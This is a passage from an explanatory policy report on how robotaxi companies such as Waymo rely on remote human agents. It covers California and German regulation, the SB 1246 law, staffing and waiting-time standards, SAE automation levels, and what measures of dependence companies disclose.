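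A federal order from NHTSA requires reports of crashes. According to the commission's 2024 description, the order applies if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of a collision that caused injury or property damage. The table applies the three definitions to hypothetical cases in California.

| What happens | Stoppage event (commission) | Immobilisation (DMV) | Crash report (NHTSA) |
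|---|---|---|---|
| A car waits ten minutes in a lane for an agent's answer, then drives on | Yes | No | No |
| The answer never comes, and someone drives the car away | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wrong answer sends a car past a school bus within a minute, without a crash | No | No | No |
| A wrong answer leads to a collision with injuries | Only if the car was also stuck for two minutes | Only if someone had to retrieve it | Yes |

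The third case is like the one in Austin. If police cited the company, the commission's separate rules would require it to report the citation, but not whether an agent had given a wrong answer. Such cases can easily go unnoticed unless a bus camera records them or a regulator investigates.

### The trade-secret dispute

Under the commission's General Order 66-D, a company can claim that data it files is confidential, and Waymo and Cruise had done so for some of their data on trips, incidents and complaints. In 2023 San Francisco asked the commission to decide in advance which categories would be public, and wanted precise incident locations to be among them. The commission postponed the question in its 2024 decision because companies had not yet had a chance to claim confidentiality for the new categories, including stoppage events.

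The blackout made the question urgent. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Waymo published its total number of stops, but had earlier argued that even this figure was confidential because it could help others work out how intensively the company used its fleet.

This argument is much stronger for exact times and locations than for a city-wide total. A competitor could learn from locations where demand is high and where Waymo keeps its cars. It could learn little from a single total for an exceptional evening, since the number also depends on traffic, how long each car waited and how many times the same car stopped. Waymo has a better claim to secrecy for its ratio of agents to cars, because a rival planning its own service could use that ratio directly.

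In 2024, Waymo and the industry association also objected that data on routine stops could mislead the public. The commission called the concern premature, but it was reasonable. After the blackout, several accounts treated the number of stops as a number of cars, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) referred to "thousands" of stalled Waymo robotaxis when Waymo had 829 in the area. But publishing the number of different cars and the length of their stops would have prevented much of the confusion.

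### Lurie's letter and the law of September 2026

A few weeks after the gridlock of 4 July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Lurie, who has championed driverless cars as good for the local economy, wanted companies to prove that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy their cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other major events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches.

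The legislature was already considering SB 1246, a bill by Senator Dave Cortese. SEIU California, a labour union organisation, sponsored it, and driverless-car companies opposed it. Cities supported it partly because the state did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled car, as Conklin (2026) argued for the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, after lawmakers had removed several of its strictest requirements. The final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), though the site's summary still describes an earlier draft.

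| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | At least one remote worker for every three passenger cars | No ratio |
| Location and licence of remote assistants | In the United States, with a California licence | No new rule; remote drivers must be in the United States with a licence valid in California |
| Response by remote staff | Immediate, to all calls and incidents | Immediate, except when wider telecommunications failures affect the car's connection |
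| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch; the DMV must set reasonable arrival times |
| Records | Include remote assistants' staffing and assignments | Include technicians' response times, but not remote assistants' staffing |

In the law's opening findings, the legislature declares that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States, but the section that imposes the location requirement covers only remote drivers. The law therefore does not affect Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines.

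The revised section 38751 contains the most important new duty for confirmation checks. A company must employ and assign enough people to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". It must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its planning.

This duty appears in the part of the section about the emergency telephone line, so a company might argue that "calls" means calls from officials. But the same paragraph refers to remote assistance sessions and to the car's mobile connection, which suggests that "calls" includes requests from cars. The law does not define "immediately". A team smaller than the fleet cannot guarantee every car an immediate answer, so in practice someone will have to decide how long a wait is acceptable.

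The exception for telecommunications failures could also matter, because a Waymo spokesperson initially attributed some of the December delays to poor connectivity after the power cut. A company that relies on the exception should have to show how much of each delay came from the network and how much from a shortage of agents.

From July 2028, cities will be able to sue over some violations. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician as required or to tell local authorities about a fleet-wide failure. The penalty can reach $10,000 per car if a car interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. These penalties do not cover the duty to respond immediately by remote means, so a city could not sue under these provisions because an agent took an hour to answer a car. The DMV enforces that duty, mainly through permits.

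### What federal regulators cover

Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's paper. NHTSA revised its reporting order in June 2025, and California's DMV will require crash reports in the federal format even if the federal requirement ends. But crash reports are a poor source of information about remote assistance, because most delayed answers from remote assistants, and many wrong ones, cause no collision.

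Recalls can deal with dangerous behaviour before anyone crashes, as Waymo's school-bus recall did. A recall corrects a defect in the vehicle, which clearly covers software but less clearly covers a shortage of agents or a badly designed training course. One of Waymo's freeway recalls did include changes to remote assistance, but these were part of a software remedy. NHTSA can also ask about agents during an investigation, as it did over the school buses, which helps with a particular problem but does not set a standard for every company.

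Senator Edward Markey wants such a standard. On 31 March 2026, he asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote agents. Senator Markey's office (2026) also announced that he would soon introduce a bill. The bill would cover where agents work, their qualifications, the communication delay between car and agent, and reporting by companies.

The announcement does not mention staffing levels or how long a car may wait for an agent. A limit on transmission delay would make little difference in a blackout, when a car may wait minutes for an agent to become free but the signal takes only a fraction of a second to travel. The reporting requirement could help more if companies had to disclose how long cars wait and how often they request help, information that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

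Congress could also weaken the state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would create a national framework for driverless cars. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April would override all state and local laws on these cars. The committee said it was speculative whether the bill would pass or keep that provision. If it passed with that provision but without rules on remote staff, companies could escape California's requirements without facing federal ones.

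### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has regulated driverless operation since July 2021, mainly in sections 1d to 1l. Every driverless car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the car during a trip and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously.

Under section 1e, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself into a minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the car would stop, propose crossing the line, and wait for approval.

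Under Section 1f, the supervisor must assess the proposal and may approve it only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If a supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the car must check it and refuse if it would put anyone at risk. The car must also go into a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limits of its system or loses a secure connection to the supervisor.

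The car's keeper, usually the company that operates it, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The keeper is also liable for injuries and damage in a crash, even if no one proves it was at fault, and its insurance must cover the supervisor. Supervisors are personally liable only under the general rules on negligence. The victim of a crash caused by a wrong approval can therefore claim from the keeper without proving whether the software or the supervisor was to blame.

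Under the German procedure, the supervisor in Austin would have had to approve driving past the bus, rather than answer whether it was a school bus with active signals. Stating the consequence makes a careless mistake less likely. But the procedure applies mainly to cars that cannot lawfully or technically continue on their own. A car that can legally cross a dark junction, and asks only as a precaution, does not need the supervisor's approval under this rule.

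German law also would not prevent a backlog by itself. The Road Traffic Act does not limit the number of cars per supervisor or set a deadline in seconds for approving a manoeuvre. Cars that found safe places to stop would at least block fewer junctions while they waited.

### Minimum staffing or flexibility

Missy Cummings told the Cyprus Mail after the blackout that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Both thought companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size matters because a fleet too small to overwhelm its remote agents with requests can grow large enough to do so within a year.

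The simplest requirement would be a fixed ratio, as in the first version of SB 1246. At one agent for every three cars, the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area would have needed 277 agents. If all the cars had asked at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would have waited about three minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for a team of 70. For Waymo's full fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, the same ratio would require 1,000 agents on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

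A ratio also does not depend on how often cars ask for help. After Waymo's outage update, cars that can cross dark signals without confirmation should need fewer agents, but a company that made this improvement would still have to employ as many as one that did not. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the draft imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and assistants, though their work differs greatly. That criticism is sound, because a remote driver is occupied the whole time the car moves, while an assistant may need only a few seconds.

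The industry had a similar objection to the 10-minute limit for technicians. Its representatives pointed out that some Californian highways have more than 60 miles between exits, and that the average Los Angeles commute takes almost 32 minutes. These are reasons to vary the deadline by location, but they don't apply to remote agents, who can answer a car in the desert as quickly as one in San Francisco if the connection is good.

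A limit on waiting times would leave companies more freedom than a ratio, because they could meet it by hiring agents, sharing answers between cars, or making cars ask less often. For instance, a regulator could require companies to answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds on ordinary days, and every request within five minutes during a simulated blackout. With the simulation, Koopman could also get the kind of proof he wants without waiting for a real emergency such as an earthquake.

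Such a limit might lead agents to rush their answers, or lead a company to stop its cars from asking for help in situations where an agent would have prevented a crash. The regulator would therefore need figures on wrong answers and on mistakes by cars that did not ask, as well as on waiting times.

This weakens the industry's case for having both flexibility and confidentiality. If a company may choose its own methods, someone outside the company has to be able to check the results. The regulator could do this with confidential data and publish only totals for each company, which would protect most real trade secrets. SB 1246 requires the DMV to publish quarterly summaries by manufacturer, but the summaries need not include how long cars wait for an agent. The law also lets each company estimate its own peak demand for remote sessions and does not specify how the DMV should check whether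 the estimate is high enough.

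## Is a car that asks for confirmation fully autonomous?

"Fully autonomous" can mean that nobody is in the car, that nobody is driving it, or that it can finish its trips without human help. Waymo's driverless cars have nobody at the wheel, and under the usual engineering definitions nobody drives them remotely. But no published evidence shows that they can operate without human help, and a car that waits at a dark signal until an agent answers depends on that agent.

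### Three meanings of "fully autonomous"

An empty driver's seat is the easiest of these to check, since anyone can look through the window. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo says it wants people to get around "without the need for anyone in the driver's seat", and its service does this. That isn't true of every company Senator Edward Markey questioned. His office notes that Motional's cars typically have a person on board to supervise them. Tesla writes in its letter that it has run a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, but does not say whether employees ride in the cars.

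It is harder to tell whether anyone is driving, because the driver could be in another state. Waymo uses no remote drivers, and this is what it meant when it told Markey that its system is "fully autonomous". TÜV SÜD's auditors also looked at whether the remote agents' work counts as assistance rather than driving. Five of the other six companies say that nobody can drive their vehicles remotely, while Tesla allows it as a last resort.

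Koopman is not persuaded, arguing that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving task. He says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. An agent who confirms that a signal is dark gives the car similar information.

Companies seldom claim that their cars can always finish a trip unaided. Nuro says its system handles "the vast majority" of situations independently. If Motional's staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays where it stopped and the company may send someone to it. Tesla comes closest to claiming full independence, saying its system can drive in "both common and uncommon scenarios" without remote assistance. But in the same answer, it says its remote operators are responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression" when a car asks for help.

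Most of the companies claim only that the vehicle stays safe without help. For example, an Aurora truck that pulls off the freeway because nobody has answered its request for help is safe, but its load is late. BSI (2023), the British standards body, makes the same distinction in its definition of remote assistance, which includes help to continue a trip but excludes driving, fallback and urgent safety interventions.

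No driver is completely independent. A human taxi driver who calls a tow truck because of a broken axle is still the taxi's driver. How often a car needs help and what it does when none comes are therefore more useful questions than whether it ever needs help.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard intended to be useful in law, the media and public debate as well as in engineering, discourages the word "autonomous". Its reasoning is that a system that depends on communication or cooperation with outsiders is better described as cooperative. A car that relies on an agent's answer at a dark junction fits that description, even if the software does all the driving.

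### Why a Level 4 car may ask for help

A remote assistant neither drives nor has to take over, so under J3016 asking for help does not lower a car's level. A June 2021 SAE International interview gives the example of a driverless car making a passing manoeuvre. The car is Level 3 if a remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, but Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car carries them out itself.

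A car can ask for confirmation and still be Level 4. Susanna Gallun told Junko Yoshida, in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, that typical examples of remote assistance include "authorizing the system to proceed". German law also treats driverless operation and human approval as compatible, since it requires a supervisor who can approve manoeuvres.

Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) points out that a Level 4 car can do without a steering wheel. But Level 4 doesn't guarantee that the car will complete its trip. A car that parked at the kerb whenever it met a dark signal could still be Level 4, even though it wouldn't work well as a taxi.

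Changing Lanes defends Waymo's arrangement by comparing the agents to air traffic controllers, who guide planes without flying them. The comparison supports Waymo's claim that its agents do not drive. But a pilot at a busy airport cannot take off without clearance, so a person who does all the flying may still be unable to complete the journey without help.

### Smith's case for Level 3

Bryant Walker Smith thinks the car's automation level depends on what it does while it waits for confirmation. He would class it as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

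The argument is that a Level 4 system must handle difficulties itself, so a car that waits in a traffic lane for a person to solve the problem has left part of its job to that person. J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for some last-resort stops. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), this can include stopping in place with hazard lights on when a person fails to respond. A car that did this at a junction with dark signals because no agent had answered would resemble a Level 3 car whose driver had fallen asleep.

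Under J3016, even a stop in a traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition, which makes this dispute possible. The older 2016 edition of SAE International's *J3016* includes an example closer to what most people would expect, in which a Level 4 car has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, drives to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

Smith has been pushing for four years for the definition to include a minimum standard, which he calls a floor. He also regrets that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition", presumably because almost any reduction in risk could count as mitigation.

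A minimum standard could not require every car to leave the road, since a car with a broken axle can't. It could, for instance, require a car that still works to leave an active lane when it can do so safely. That would matter a great deal at dark signals, where the waiting car usually has nothing wrong with it.

### A dark signal when nobody answers

Suppose a Waymo car stops at the line of a junction with dark traffic signals and requests confirmation, but every agent is busy. The car's procedure for lost contact would not apply, because the connection still works.

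For the first few seconds, the car is Level 4 on either reading. A human driver would also stop and look before crossing. After ten minutes, the classification depends on what the engineers built:

- If the car gives up on the agent after a minute and crosses when the way is clear, or turns right and parks, it is still Level 4 on either reading.
- If it abandons the trip and stays in the lane with its hazard lights on, it may have reached a minimal risk condition as J3016 defines one. Smith would object that a human driver would not stay there.
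- If it just keeps waiting, it is neither continuing the trip nor falling back to a safe state, and only an agent can release it. Smith's argument is strongest here.

Waymo's account of its cars at dark signals suggests the last of these designs, unless the software has an unpublished time limit.

Even then, Level 3 is an awkward label, because it depends on a person who can take over the driving. Waymo's agents cannot do that, so a car left waiting would have nobody in that role. Smith's argument therefore works better as a criticism that such a design falls short of Level 4 than as a reason to classify the car as Level 3.

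Koopman's suggestion that the car drops to Level 2 while it asks for help has the same problem, but more seriously. He points out that J3016 allows such changes mid-journey, but Level 2 needs continuous human supervision, and when every agent is busy, nobody is even looking at the pictures from the car.

A Level 4 system has to handle dark signals during a blackout if they are inside the car's operational design domain, and otherwise has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Waymo therefore could not defend the Level 4 label by arguing that a blackout is exceptional.

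The problem was also foreseeable. In December 2024 a federal advisory committee warned that driverless cars might fail at junctions with broken signals and might stop in hazardous places when a power cut slowed their communication with human advisers. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, quoted this warning to the Senate as an example of what companies had failed to imagine.

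In the same answers, Smith proposes treating the company as the driver. The company acts through both its software and its remote staff, so it is responsible whether a car blocks a junction because of a software rule or because no agent was free. This assigns responsibility sensibly and makes the choice between Level 3 and Level 4 less important. But the public still would not know how much of the work people do, which is what Markey wanted to find out.

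### Why the companies would not say how often their cars ask

Markey asked for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share that changed the car's driving plan. None of the seven companies gave either figure.

| Company | Response to the question about frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies; operational details are proprietary, but Markey's staff can have a briefing |
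| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and without a standard measure the numbers could mislead; confidential |
| Motional | Describes how the mix of requests has changed, but gives no rate and no reason |
| Nuro | Details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skips the question; cites trade secrets for its unanswered questions in general |
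| Waymo | The rate per mile is falling and the raw number is not material; a trade secret that would show rivals its engineering progress |
| Zoox | Explains that staff help only when a car asks, but gives no rate and no reason |

May Mobility has the best argument against publishing, because companies do count different things, but they could fix this by agreeing on a standard measure. Waymo is probably right that a rival could learn something from its rate. Nuro's security concern is reasonable for details of its network, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use an average number of requests per mile.

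Markey's office objects that cars that often need guidance still rely heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely. It also argues that companies that make bold safety claims owe the public this information. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely and because it sells "Full Self-Driving", which requires constant human supervision.

The office also points out that several companies design their cars to stop if they cannot reach an agent, which it takes as proof that the cars rely on agents. Motional says that it stops its cars "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet. Both may be right, because even if a company chooses this rule purely as a precaution, its passengers' trips still depend on the connection.

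### Cruise's figures from 2023

Unlike these seven companies, Cruise published figures. In November 2023, after a report that its cars depended on human operators, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the technology forum Hacker News that the cars were "being remotely assisted (RA) 2-4% of the time on average" in complex urban areas, according to Gizmodo. Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that the cars often started these sessions proactively.

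The two figures are consistent. At an average of 10 mph, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles. Between 2% and 4% of that time is roughly 30 to 70 seconds, which is a plausible length for a session.

Vogt also wrote that there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) includes the same remark. The rate of requests therefore partly reflects what agents cost. If agents are cheap, a company may let its cars keep making requests they don't need to make.

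Cruise's robotaxi service ended after a crash that same year. As Smith recounts, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and a Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. The company showed regulators a video of the first collision without mentioning the dragging. It later settled with her, admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise's 2023 figures cannot be applied to Waymo's fleet in 2026, but Waymo's staffing allows a rough comparison. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 of them would have to be moving at any moment to cover four million miles a week. Its 70 agents, if they were never idle, could help about 4% of those cars at a time. Waymo's share of time with assistance is therefore unlikely to be much above the top of Cruise's range, and is probably well below it because agents also spend time waiting for requests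 and talking to the police.

### Why a bare rate misleads

Waymo says its cars may ask for confirmation even when they can confidently proceed. AVSC (2023), the industry consortium's earlier guide, instead describes requests that arise when circumstances go beyond what the system was designed to handle. Two companies with equally capable cars could therefore report very different request rates because one sets its cars to ask early.

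It also matters whether the car is moving when it asks. A car that asks about cones far ahead and works out the answer before it reaches them delays nobody, but if it asks while stopped at a junction, the traffic behind it has to wait too.

Finally, answers differ in how much they affect what the car does. In Austin, the agent's "No" led a stopped car to drive past a school bus, but an answer has no effect if it arrives after the car has resolved the question on its own. The table compares two invented fleets.

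| Per 1,000 miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 20 |
| Requests made while stopped | 10 | 18 |
| Requests that an agent answers | 20 | 20 |
| Answers that change what the car does | 1 | 10 |

The request counts in the top row are a poor measure of how much each fleet depends on people. Fleet A asks ten times as often as Fleet B, but its cars resolve 180 of their 200 requests before an agent answers, and the other 20 answers rarely change what the cars do. Fleet B rarely asks, usually when its cars are already stuck, and half of the answers change what they do.

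A falling rate is just as hard to interpret. The software may have improved, or the company may have programmed its cars to stop asking, as Waymo did for dark signals in a known power cut. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, argues that needing help is not a failure, because any useful machine of this kind will meet situations that are new to it. He worries that the machine may fail to ask when it should, may not be safe while it waits, or may act on bad advice. A company could cut its request rate to zero and make the first problem much worse.

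### What Waymo's crash figures can show

The companies would prefer the public to judge them by results. They argue that the agents are only an extra safeguard, because the software does the driving and can reject bad advice. On this view, a careful driver would also ask for a second opinion, and criticising companies for this would encourage them to let their cars proceed on a guess.

Their safety records support this case. Motional reports no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Nuro reports 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

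This comparison is Waymo's own, and it depends on how the company estimates the human crash rate. If it is roughly right, the service as a whole injures far fewer people than human drivers would. It is also good evidence that agents' mistakes seldom lead to serious injuries, since frequent injuries from wrong answers would show up in the total.

The figure cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the software alone, because the agents were helping throughout those miles. Serious crashes are so rare that preventing even a few could change the figure substantially. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had three, a reduction of 90%. If agents answered one question every ten miles, and one answer in a million prevented a serious crash, they would have prevented about 13. Without the agents, the cars would have had 16 serious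 crashes, a reduction of about 47%.

These numbers are invented, and the agents may in fact contribute almost nothing, since the car brakes and swerves on its own in an emergency. But a confirmation check at a dark junction is meant to stop a car from crossing when it should not, so some of the agents' answers have probably prevented collisions.

An average over 127 million miles is also a poor measure of how the cars perform in rare emergencies. If all 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area had driven at 15 mph for six hours, they would have covered about 75,000 miles, less than 0.1% of that distance, so the fleet could do very badly on such an evening without noticeably changing the average. Crash counts also exclude cases where a car blocks an ambulance without a collision.

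### Measures that would describe dependence better

The number of requests per mile would be more useful if companies reported it separately for each type of situation, because that would show where the software is weak. A single total might not show either change if requests at dark signals fell while requests about police gestures rose.

For each kind, companies could report the share of requests that came from cars stopped in an active lane. A car that asks while moving and then has to stop should count from the moment it stops. Otherwise a company could improve its figure by having its cars ask a few metres earlier.

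The average time to answer can hide very long waits. If 99 requests take ten seconds each and one takes half an hour, the average is only about 28 seconds. Waymo could truthfully describe that as "a matter of seconds", but one car would have blocked a lane for 30 minutes. A better report would give the longest waits, or the time within which agents answered 99% of requests, for both the busiest hour and the whole quarter. It should also include requests that nobody answered.

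A count of the answers that changed a car's action should compare what the car did with what it would have done if no answer had arrived. For example, a car at a dark signal may plan to cross, ask for confirmation and get a "yes". A company might record no change because the answer agrees with the plan, but if the car would have stayed at the line without an answer, the agent caused it to move. Engineers could estimate what the car would have done by replaying recorded situations in simulation with the answer removed, which would also give some idea of how many collisions the agents prevent.

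A company could first publish its rule for when no answer arrives, stating only how long a car waits at a dark signal and what it does next. This would reveal little to competitors. A regulator could then test the rule on a closed course by withholding answers and recording how many cars cross, park or stay in the lane. The results would settle much of the dispute over whether these cars are Level 3 or Level 4, because Smith's objection applies only to cars that stay in the lane.

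None of these measures would detect a car that should have asked but did not, so driving records matter too. Smith argues that safety data must be open to verification and include failures as well as successes. Cruise's incomplete account of its crash supports his view.

A passenger or a fire chief would learn more from data on how often a car needs a human agent's answer, and what it does without one, than from the words "fully autonomous". For example, a company could say that its cars need an agent's answer to complete one trip in 200, and that they park within two minutes if no answer comes.
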